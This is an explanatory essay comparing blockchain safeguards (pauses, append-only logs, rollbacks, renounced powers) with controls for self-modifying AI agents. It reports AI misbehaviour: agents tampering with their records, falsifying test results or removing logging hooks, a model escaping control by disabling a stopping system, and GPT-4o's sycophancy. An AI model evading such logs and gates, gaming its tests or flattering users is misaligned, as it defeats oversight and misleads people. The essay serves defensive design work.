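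L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* compares how rollups limit the power to pause a chain. At Scroll, a small multisig can pause the whole chain indefinitely. Under the original design, only a majority of the Security Council could have restarted it, so a few members could have kept it stopped by refusing. Scroll therefore let a minority of the council lift the pause. The Superchain, a group of rollups that includes Base, uses a pause that expires automatically. Arbitrum One has no separate pauser, so a pause needs nine of the 12 signatures. This protects users from a stolen pause key, but under the table's assumptions it makes a quick response much less certain.

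A power to cancel proposals needs limits too. ENS, the naming service, has a council that can cancel proposals but, according to ENS DAO, can't propose or amend them. ENS warns that someone who took over the council's multisig could cancel every proposal, including any that would remove the power. Anyone can end the power after two years. An attacker could therefore block repairs for as long as two years, but couldn't use the power to take the treasury.

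The harder problem is repairing the system after a successful pause. If the repair must go through the slow process, the system stays stopped until that process finishes. On Arbitrum, users would be unable to trade or repay loans for about 18 days, which helps explain why the project accepts the risk of instant upgrades.

Many AI agents could stay stopped that long without serious harm. A company can usually manage for a few weeks without an agent that drafts reports, so the agent's operator has little reason to let anyone install unreviewed code in a hurry. Stopping is riskier for an agent that guards a network against intruders, because an attacker could exploit the pause. An agent halted midway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

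If Control Room, the system that does the stopping, fails or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose access to their models until it is working again. This prevents a model from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it also lets an attacker stop all of OpenAI's frontier research by doing the same. For research, this mostly means lost time. If hospitals or power companies relied on agents controlled by such a system, they would also need a safe way to operate without those agents.

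## Public logs of changes

When Arbitrum's Security Council froze the money stolen from KelpDAO, it changed a contract's code, used the new code and restored the original in a single operation. Comparing the contract's code before and after would have shown no difference. Outsiders could still check what the council had done because a blockchain keeps every transaction, including those that undo earlier ones.

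An AI company could likewise change an agent's instructions for an afternoon and then change them back. Nobody outside the company would know if it kept no log, and it could later edit the entries in an ordinary one. An append-only log accepts new entries only at the end and lets outsiders detect whether any old entries have been altered.

### How the proofs work

Suppose an agent's log has eight entries, each describing one change. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing any byte of any entry changes the root, so the 32-byte root is enough to identify the contents of the whole log.

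Suppose an auditor knows the root and wants to check that the log contains entry 3. The operator supplies that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the outcome with the root. If they match, the entry is in the log. The size of such an inclusion proof is roughly

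proof size = log₂(number of entries) × 32 bytes

so doubling the length of the log adds only one hash. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. Zhang also cites a 2009 design by Crosby and Wallach that needed about 3 KB of proof for 80 million events. The formula gives only 864 bytes for a log of that length, so their figure presumably includes more than one bare inclusion proof. At half a kilobyte per entry, the log itself would take up about 40 GB.

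A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the earlier part of the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the saved root together with it and should get the current root. If the operator has altered entry 2 since then, the result won't match. Other log lengths may need several hashes, but this proof also grows only logarithmically with the length of the log.

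The auditor must have saved the old root or be able to get it from someone other than the operator. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to customers and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass both tests, and only comparing the roots would expose the trick. On a blockchain, many computers hold the same history and would detect a different version. The operator of a private log can get much of this protection by regularly publishing the log's root somewhere the operator can't alter it.

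The two proofs show that an entry is in the log at a certain position and that nobody has changed it since the auditor saved the root. They don't show that the entry is true, that the log is complete, or that anyone has understood it.

### The hidden proxies of 2025

In July 2025, security researchers disclosed an attack in which people looking up a contract's implementation saw the legitimate one while another contract was in control. Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* (short for "Clandestine Proxy In the Middle of Proxy") explains how the deception worked.

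The attacker found new proxies whose developers had not yet run the set-up function, and ran it first. This placed the attacker's contract between the proxy and the intended implementation, and the developers' set-up then appeared to succeed. The attacker's contract passed most requests to the legitimate implementation, so users noticed nothing. At the end of each transaction, it wrote its own address back into the proxy so that an ordinary upgrade would not remove it.

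Most people check a contract on a block explorer, a website that displays blockchain data. Etherscan, the most popular one, identified a proxy's implementation by reading its storage slots, but different proxy designs use different slots. The infected proxies followed the ERC-1967 standard, but the attacker put the legitimate implementation's address in a slot that an older OpenZeppelin design had used, and Etherscan displayed that address instead of the one in use.

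The attacker's contracts also emitted misleading "Upgraded" events. The blockchain can prove that a contract emitted an event, but not that the event is true. Anyone who monitors upgrades only through these events is relying on the code they are trying to check.

For weeks, public transaction records showed that a request to an infected proxy led to two delegatecalls instead of one. A monitor that compared the code each request ran with the approved code hash could have raised an alarm. Two researchers at the security firm Venn eventually noticed several suspicious set-ups and alerted Dedaub on 8 July. Dedaub then searched its database of blockchain records for the same pattern and found affected contracts on several blockchains.

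The public record also made the rescue harder, because any project that moved its money to safety would alert the attacker. The rescuers spent 36 hours contacting projects privately, and most of the projects then acted at about the same time. Dedaub estimated that at least tens of millions of dollars were at risk, and reported that the rescue removed most of the threat.

DefiLlama's *Kinto Bridge* reports that on 10 July an attacker used a hidden proxy to create about 110,000 counterfeit tokens of Kinto, a blockchain built on Ethereum, and drain some 577 ether from lending pools. It puts the loss at $1.55 million. Venn had tried to warn every vulnerable project before going public, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kinto token crashes; community claims rug pull, Kinto claims hack* quotes its admission that "the Kinto token was not found". Kinto's co-founder confirmed that the project had received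 no warning, according to ChainCatcher. Kinto announced in September that it was closing, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum L2 Kinto Shuts Down after July Exploit as ‘Fundraising Options Disappeared’*.

Publicity did not end these attacks. Halborn's *What Is a CPIMP Attack in DeFi Smart Contracts* describes a similar theft of about $1 million from USPD, a digital dollar, in December 2025. The attacker had taken control of its proxy months earlier. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenZeppelin, warn that proxies remain vulnerable unless developers deploy and set them up in the same transaction. At Drift, too, accounts the attacker had prepared were visible on the blockchain for days before the theft.

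### Recording what an agent does

Records of AI agents are usually much easier to alter than a blockchain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 11 agent-tracing tools and found none that made tampering with stored records detectable. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

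PunkGo, the system in Zhang's paper, is for people who run agents on their own computers. A program called the kernel records each action's actor, type, target and time, along with a hash of the details. It can also hold certain actions until a person approves them. If an agent's self-description is a file, an edit submitted through PunkGo would add a log entry with the hash of the new text.

In Zhang's tests, a typical action took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to record, and the kernel handled roughly 400 actions a second. Zhang altered one of five stored entries without going through the kernel, and its inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. The kernel recorded the 15 permitted actions but refused the other five without logging them. For change control it would be better to log refusals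 as well, which Zhang suggests as an optional extension, because a reviewer would want to know if an agent had tried 50 times to edit its own tests.

PunkGo's users still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. Anyone with full control of the computer can alter the entries and build a new tree, and nobody will notice unless an earlier root was saved elsewhere. The kernel also relies on agents to report the results of the programs they run, and it checks only that each report has the right format.

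Agent Flight Recorder keeps more detail about each action, in eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software checked it against, and the result
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the information the agent had used
- the versions of its code and tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The recorded code versions are especially useful for investigating self-modification. If an agent starts behaving badly, an investigator can look for the first action taken with different code. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, so the log may not show why the agent changed its code.

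After each batch of events, the recorder publishes a root on a blockchain. An intruder who takes over the computer can still rewrite events recorded since the last published root, so smaller batches leave fewer events exposed but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. Publishing on a rollup such as Base is the cheaper option.

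| Events in each batch | Period open to rewriting | Cost on a rollup | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. The tests included editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and creating forks, which are rival versions that share an early history. The full system detected every case. Without the published roots, it missed all the forks because each version was internally consistent. Nearly all the test data was synthetic. The 38 events from real coding agents were used only to measure speed and storage.

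### What an agent's log can miss

Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for complete coverage. It protects the events it receives, but an action that bypasses it is not recorded. An agent that can rewrite its harness might remove the line that sends events to the recorder, deliberately or by accident, and the existing entries would still pass every test. The recorder therefore has to be outside the code the agent can edit, at a gateway that every action must pass through, like the check OpenAI's Control Room makes before a model can produce more output. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running that gateway in secure hardware so that outsiders could verify its code.

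If a recorder has a 1% chance of missing each change, independently, it has about a 55% chance of missing at least one of 80 changes. Readers can't tell from the log whether any changes are missing, or which ones.

In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric, the system in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's paper, recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through a common standard. But it captured only about 65% of all the expected evidence, because it didn't yet cover some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

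False records are a practical concern for self-improving agents. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the suspected tampering concerned recording. If an agent's code changes a failed test to a pass before sending the result to the log, the log will preserve the false result, with a valid proof that nobody has altered the entry. The program that runs the test should therefore send the result to the log without passing it through code the agent can edit.

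Publishing an agent's log may expose users' emails or medical details, which they may later ask the operator to delete. The operator can instead publish only hashes of the entries and keep the contents encrypted elsewhere. Agent Flight Recorder can give an auditor the key to one event without revealing other events. But the public can't judge a change from its hash. At most, they can confirm that the record the operator later shows an auditor is the same one it made at the time.

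### A log that contains the agent's rules

PunkGo and Agent Flight Recorder add a log to an existing agent. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that instead reconstructs the agent's state from its log. The log records the agent's goals, rules, tool calls and results, as well as any change to its rules. Each entry can link to the earlier entry that caused it, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back through the steps that led to it.

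ActiveGraph can replay a run by reading the log entries in order. A language model might answer the same question differently a second time, so ActiveGraph stores each response and reuses it in the replay. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's routines and reports the first entry that differs from the original.

Nakajima demonstrated this with an agent that researched three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls, and a repeat run gave identical counts. Both runs used stored responses, so the comparison tested the record-keeping, not whether a live agent would behave the same way twice.

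A reviewer could also copy a run up to a chosen entry, change one rule, and compare what happens next with the original run. This would be useful for judging a change that an agent proposes to itself. But Nakajima says only that the design might support self-improvement, and did not build or test an agent that modified itself.

Nakajima does not describe a hash tree or a published root, so users have to trust whoever stores the log. They also have to trust that the log includes every rule that affects the agent. If a routine reads a setting from an outside file, a strict replay may reveal the omission, but only if the setting has changed by then and the change affects the result.

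### Grok's published instructions

Companies can also publish the changes they make to an agent. xAI promised to do this after an unauthorised change to its Grok chatbot on X in May 2025. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the company's account, which dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change altered the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

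xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Besides the extra checks on its employees, it promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", as IT-Online reported.

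The first serious test came two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. Grok's account attributed them to several instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was missing from the published history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was updating the history by hand, and Willison advised the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

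Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* links to the exact lines xAI added in mid-July to stop Grok from basing its opinions on what Elon Musk had said. The public could read this correction, but not all of the instructions blamed for the original problem.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, described xAI as regularly publishing its prompts. xAI seems to have stopped soon afterwards. In September 2026, its GitHub page listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other projects there in August and September. AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* (2026) says Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August. It seems unlikely that xAI released it without changing any instructions.

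Anthropic has kept up the practice for longer, publishing the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits it with continuing to do so. The institute's 2025 assessment notes that the published prompts don't apply to businesses that reach Claude through its API, and that they left out descriptions of some tools. Willison converted Anthropic's archive into a series of dated files to see which lines had changed between two models.

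For both companies, readers must trust that the published text is what the model receives. A hash tree would make later edits to the archive detectable, but it would not have revealed the instruction missing from xAI's history. A company can close this gap by making publication a condition of running the software.

### Apple's log of server software

Apple uses such a condition in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it said it would enter a measurement of all the code running on the servers in a public append-only log. The user's device sends data only if the server's attestation shows that its software is in the log. Lit Protocol also enters its software builds in a public log, but its key service checks a list of approved hashes, not that log.

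Under Apple's rule, software that is missing from the log receives no user data. Apple could not secretly send one person's requests to a special version of the software, because it would have to list that version where anyone could see it. This guarantee depends on the hardware, the software on each device that checks the log, and outsiders who watch for unexpected entries.

Apple also promised to publish the software itself for researchers to inspect, within 90 days of listing it or when the update became available, whichever came first. A version may therefore handle requests before outsiders can examine it. They will know from the log which version to ask about, but the log doesn't give them time to review it before release, as a timelock can.

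The same rule would suit a chatbot's instructions. If Grok's servers had rejected any system prompt whose text was not in a public log, the change of 14 May would have been public before it affected any answers. An employee who could add entries to the log could still have made the change, but users could have read it there instead of having to infer from Grok's replies that something was wrong.

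A self-modifying agent could follow this rule for new versions of its harness and instructions. Its memory changes too often, and contains too much private information, to publish in full, but the operator could publish a hash of it every hour. If the agent later did something harmful, investigators could use the hashes to check that the copy of the memory they received dated from within an hour of the incident.

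## Undoing a change

A log can help investigators find the change that caused a problem, but somebody still has to undo that change. "Rollback" covers three jobs that differ greatly in difficulty. Restoring code means running the earlier version again. Restoring state means returning stored data, such as balances or an agent's memory, to what it was before the change. Reversing effects means undoing what the system has already done in the outside world.

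Suppose a savings service installs a new implementation that credits ten times the correct interest, and the team notices after three days. Pointing the proxy back at the old implementation restores the code in one transaction. But the balances are in the proxy's storage, so the old code will pay out the inflated amounts. To restore the state, the team has to correct every account while allowing for the deposits and withdrawals of the past three days. If users have already withdrawn the extra interest, the team may only be able to ask for it back. About two weeks after Compound's faulty Proposal 62, users had returned only part of the COMP they had wrongly claimed.

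The old code may also misread the new data. If the new implementation stored something in a slot that the old one uses for another purpose, rolling back causes the same kind of clash as a bad upgrade. A rollback, like an upgrade, therefore needs to be tested on a copy of the live data.

### The DAO fork

Ethereum's best-known reversal of state was in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund whose token holders voted on how to use its money. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $53 million. WithSecure Labs (2016) estimated the loss at a third of the fund.

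The attacker couldn't spend the money yet because it had gone into an offshoot of the fund, a "child DAO", whose rules prevented withdrawals for about 27 days. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Buterin (2016) described a plan to freeze it there. The computers running Ethereum would identify The DAO and its offshoots by their code hash and reject any transaction that reduced their balances. The plan would leave past transactions unchanged and give people time to discuss whether to return the money.

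The freeze had its own flaw. On 28 June, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the new software let people run code without paying the usual fees, which could slow the network and keep out legitimate transactions.

By mid-July the developers had prepared a more drastic change, a hard fork, in which the network adopts new software that is incompatible with the old. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the steps:

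1. The developers listed The DAO, its offshoots and their related accounts.
2. A public vote set the default in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. Operators could still choose the other option.
3. At block 1,920,000 (a block is a batch of transactions), the new software would move all the ether in the listed accounts to a recovery contract.
4. Holders of The DAO's tokens could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether.

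The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners, the operators who added new blocks, had followed it. The fork moved about 12 million ether, over three times the amount stolen, because it also collected ether that rescuers had moved to safety.

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change" because it transferred balances without altering Ethereum's rules. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* argues that the fork wasn't a rollback, because a true rollback would have cancelled everyone's later transactions. The developers could target the stolen ether because it was still locked in known accounts. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of people, returning it to The DAO's investors would have meant taking it from the buyers.

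The fork also split the network, because some people kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had held ether before the fork now held it on both chains. They needed to move one holding to a new account, because otherwise someone could copy a transaction from one chain and repeat it on the other.

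### Rewinding Cronos

A network with fewer operators can reverse its state much faster. On 30 August 2026, an attacker inflated the price of a little-traded token on Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, and used the token as collateral to borrow from Tectonic, a lending service. Cronos halted, then restarted from the last block before the attack. According to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026), the restart erased 10,961 blocks, about one hour and 54 minutes of transactions.

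Daodu reports that the rewind recovered $111.2 million of the $120.4 million borrowed. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, whose records Cronos couldn't change. White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, gives lower figures of more than $75 million borrowed and about $6 million gone. The chain was offline for almost 24 hours. White explains that it was relatively easy to halt because it has few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them.

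The DAO fork changed only the listed accounts, but the Cronos rewind cancelled every transaction made on the chain during those two hours. A seller who had been paid in that period and had already shipped the goods would have lost both the payment and the goods.

After the Neutron attack that September, the Cosmos Hub's validators made a more targeted change. White reports that they moved about 1.73 million ATOM, the network's token, from the attacker's wallet to a multisig controlled by companies that run validators. State reversals are therefore less rare than in 2016, but they still depend on reaching the money before it leaves the network.

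### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because an update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds the last step.

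| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

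The new model flattered people, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said the model had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. In an early explanation, it attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

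OpenAI noticed the problem about two days after the full release. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The new system prompt was a quicker but partial fix. Returning to the old model also undid whatever the update had improved, including any benefit from more recent training data.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old model could not undo any distress users had felt or any decisions they had made on the updated model's advice. ChatGPT can also store memories about its users. OpenAI had seen cases where these made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they generally did. Neither of its two statements mentions removing memories saved while the update was in use, so the restored model may have kept reading them.

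### Restoring an agent's self-description

Tallam tested whether an agent's memory can preserve the effects of a change after a rollback. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received messages from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it chose which messages to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

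The experiment compared four conditions on five tasks. Each task asked for advice on a workplace decision with incomplete information:

- whether to install a security patch that might break a large customer's system
- how to handle a suspicious payment
- what to tell a customer about a possible data leak
- whether to approve a contract with a vague clause
- whether to release a repair after minimal testing

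A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
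| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam used decisive style to calculate how much of the shift survived:

share remaining = (restored score − original score) ÷ (edited score with memory − original score)

= (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift therefore remained. By the same calculation, 65% of the shift in preference for action remained, as did 94% of the shifts in thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the agent had regained very little of its former caution. A reviewer who read only the restored self-description would have expected a careful agent.

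The experiment was small. The judge came from the same model family as the agent and could see the current self-description, which may have influenced its scores. The edited agent also scored at the top of the scale for decisive style, so if its real shift was larger than the scale could show, the share that remained was smaller than 68%.

A bigger difficulty is that the users' messages asked directly for the behaviour that persisted. One asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent with the original self-description might have stored and followed the same requests, but Tallam didn't test such an agent. The experiment shows that memory can outweigh a restored self-description, but not that the earlier edit caused what the memory contained.

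### Clearing the memory

Tallam ran a larger pilot with two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used ten tasks, the same four conditions and three runs of each, for 240 answers in total. Tallam used software, rather than a model acting as judge, to measure how far each answer differed in meaning from the original agent's corresponding answer. After the restoration, 78% of the difference remained for OpenAI's model and 80% for Anthropic's.

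Those percentages may be weaker support for the first result than they appear. Tallam warns that almost any addition to what a model reads might change its answers by this much. The memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam prepared in advance, so the restored agent seems to have received exactly the text it would have received had its self-description never been edited. If so, the remaining difference came from the 50 items, not the edit.

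For a larger study, Tallam planned to collect 2,700 answers and add a condition that restores the self-description and clears the memory. The result is largely predictable, because if an agent's weights haven't changed and the operator restores everything else it reads, the model receives the same input as before and behaves the same way, apart from random variation. A complete rollback works for such an agent, but it erases everything useful that the agent has learned.

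Deleting only the bad memories is less reliable. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, and that a small fraction of biased entries could have nearly the full effect. An operator who finds and deletes 90 of 100 bad notes might therefore see little improvement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, considers a corrupted skill far more dangerous than a false fact. Skills are stored procedures that the agent can run, so they can act on the world directly, and it makes sense to check them first.

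The clean-up can also do damage. *CrystalMem* (2026) reports that when an operator cuts the storage space for an agent's memory and later restores it, the agent stays less capable than before, since restoring the space doesn't recover what the agent discarded.

A dated copy of the memory gives the operator a better starting point. If an agent stores 50 notes a day and the bad change is three days old, restoring the copy from just before the change removes about 150 notes. A person could read those and put back the useful ones. After six months, there would be about 9,000 to read.

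### An agent that has already acted

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't cancel the payments it has made or the emails it has sent. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes the same point and proposes a procedure that works backwards through an agent's steps to find where the agent departed from its goal. The procedure then lists the changes the agent made to outside systems after that point and checks whether a further command can undo each one. Depending on the result, it restores the message history or asks a person to take over. For example, a command can delete a calendar entry that the agent added by mistake, but the recipient of an email may already have read it.

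A restored agent may also repeat what it did before. If an operator restores an agent to a point just before it paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. *ACRFence* (2026) found that language-model agents write different commands after a restore, so software that blocks duplicates might not recognize the second payment. ACRFence adds a small model that compares the meaning of a new command with that of earlier ones before the agent does anything irreversible.

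ActiveGraph, the framework that reconstructs an agent from its log, avoids this problem during a replay by using stored responses instead of calling outside tools again. Nakajima notes that an operator could use ActiveGraph to return to the point before an agent changed its own rules. This would not undo anything the tools had already done to the outside world.

Permissions may also have changed since the operator saved the copy. A user may have disconnected their bank account, or the agent may have used an approval that was valid only once. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines whether facts like these still hold after a restore. A rollback shouldn't give the agent back an approval it has already used, so the current list of permissions has to be stored where the rollback doesn't affect it.

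Some rollback systems are designed to keep part of the discarded history. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment, but lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt. That should help it avoid repeating a mistake on a long task. After a harmful self-modification, however, notes kept from the modified agent might bring back the behaviour the operator was trying to remove.

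### Returning to an old version

Lit Protocol can redeploy an earlier version of its service without asking its signers, because old code hashes stay on the approved list. If a new release fails, the team can restore the service without waiting for signatures. Forbidding an old version takes a separate action by two of the four signers.

Leaving the old version's hash approved is risky because Lit may have replaced that version for being unsafe. Until the signers remove the hash, the key service will still give the old version the application's keys, and its attestation will look valid. Anyone who can deploy software for Lit could bring back a known flaw, deliberately or by accident, without new signatures. At Ronin, a flaw that the developers had fixed returned in later code.

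The risk grows with each version left on the list. If there are 20 old versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that someone discovers later, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

A stricter approach is to treat a restored version as a new one that needs fresh approval. Signers can then check whether anyone has found a flaw in it since they first approved it, and whether it can still read the current data. This takes longer and requires enough signers to be available. If each of Lit's four signers has an independent 20% chance of being unreachable, the chance that fewer than two can respond is about 2.7%. That risk may be acceptable, but a timelock would also delay the rollback, as it does any other repair.

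For Shade Agents, NEAR recommends a compromise between these two approaches, which is to remove the old version perhaps a week after approving the new one. During that week the agent can return to the old version quickly, and afterwards it needs approval to do so. A week would have been enough for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, but not for Nomad, where the flaw was live for 41 days before the theft. If the old version has a known vulnerability, even a week may be too long to keep it approved.

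For a self-modifying agent, the earlier approval may also be out of date because the agent's memory has grown since. Signers would need to see how the old harness behaves with the current memory before they approve a rollback.

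## Limits that no upgrade can cross

All the safeguards described so far leave somebody with the power to change the system, even if they have to wait or get other people to agree. A blockchain project can also give up a power permanently, so that nobody can ever use it again, whether through a vote, a stolen key or a faulty upgrade. Giving up the power is much easier than knowing that nobody will ever need it again. A contract accepts commands only from addresses with permission, and its owner can give up that permission without passing it on.

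### Giving up an upgrade at ENS

Token holders at ENS, the Ethereum naming service, could once upgrade the Name Wrapper, a contract that controls users' "wrapped" names. In proposal 5.27, *Revoke the DAO's ability to upgrade the name wrapper*, nick.eth pointed out that a malicious majority could use this power to seize wrapped names, and the holders voted to give up the power.

Their admin role also let them choose the contract that supplies metadata (descriptive information) about names, a harmless power that they wanted to keep. The proposal separated the two powers in three steps.

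1. Deploy a copy of the metadata contract behind a proxy that the DAO owns.
2. Point the Name Wrapper at that proxy.
3. Give up the admin role.

After the third step, nobody can point the Name Wrapper at a different metadata contract, but ENS token holders can still replace the code behind the proxy. A hostile majority could therefore tamper with the descriptions of names, but could no longer use an upgrade to take the names.

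The change also reduces the incentive to buy votes, because a majority can no longer take wrapped names, whatever the token's price.

ENS gave up very little, because its existing plan to move to a second version of its system made the old upgrade mechanism obsolete. Few projects can be so sure that they won't need a power again after giving it up.

### A flaw that nobody can patch

On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in cryptography, "should now be treated as insecure". The mixing service Tornado Cash uses BN254 for zero-knowledge proofs, which let users show that they made a deposit without revealing which one. Anyone who could forge such a proof could withdraw other people's money.

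The foundation did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. White reports that the researcher Justin Drake saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, at a cost far below the sum it holds. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

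Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time. Nobody can change its contracts, even to patch them, so the foundation could only tell users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing. Two other privacy tools that rely on the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million.

The same design protected most deposits from the attacker who took over Tornado Cash's governance in 2023. In 2026, it means each depositor has to hear the warning and act on it themselves. If the owners of 5% of the money have lost their withdrawal details or never hear the news, about $25 million will stay exposed indefinitely.

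Giving up a power makes sense if

chance of misuse × loss from misuse > chance of needing the power × loss without it

At ENS, the chance of needing the power was close to zero. Tornado Cash's contracts permanently fixed both the rule that only a depositor may withdraw a deposit and the method of checking who is a depositor. The rule never needs to change, but the method depends on mathematics that somebody may later break.

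Making only the proof checker replaceable would not have solved the problem, because whoever could install a new checker could install one that accepts forged proofs and use it to steal the contract's money. Allowing someone only to stop new deposits would have been safer, though it couldn't have rescued the money already there.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

With an AI agent, a limit can be beyond the agent's power to change while people remain able to repair it. Zhu and Wang use this approach in their protocol for self-modifying agents. However much an agent changes about itself, three parts of the system must stay outside anything it can edit:

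- a ledger, which records every version of the agent, the version it came from, what it may do and how much it has spent
- the evidence rules, which determine whose approval a new version needs, and exclude approvers under the agent's own controller
- a gate, which checks each outside action, such as a payment, against the ledger before allowing it

The protocol assumes that any version of the agent may be hostile. Each installed version is called a generation and gets a new serial number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. Permission belongs to the generation, so copying approved code doesn't copy its permissions. In dstack, by contrast, two permitted machines that run the same approved version can both collect the application's keys.

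Replacing one version with another takes four steps.

1. The agent proposes a new version, and the ledger records it without giving it any authority.
2. An independent certifier approves that exact version.
3. The ledger reserves the old version's unspent budget for the new one. During this step, the gate refuses any new action by the old version.
4. In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one.

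If the last step were two separate transactions, a crash between them could leave both versions active, or neither. A simple proxy avoids this because it stores only one implementation address. An agent's old version may still be running after it has been replaced. The protocol doesn't have to find and stop it, because the gate will block its next action.

### Two copies of one budget

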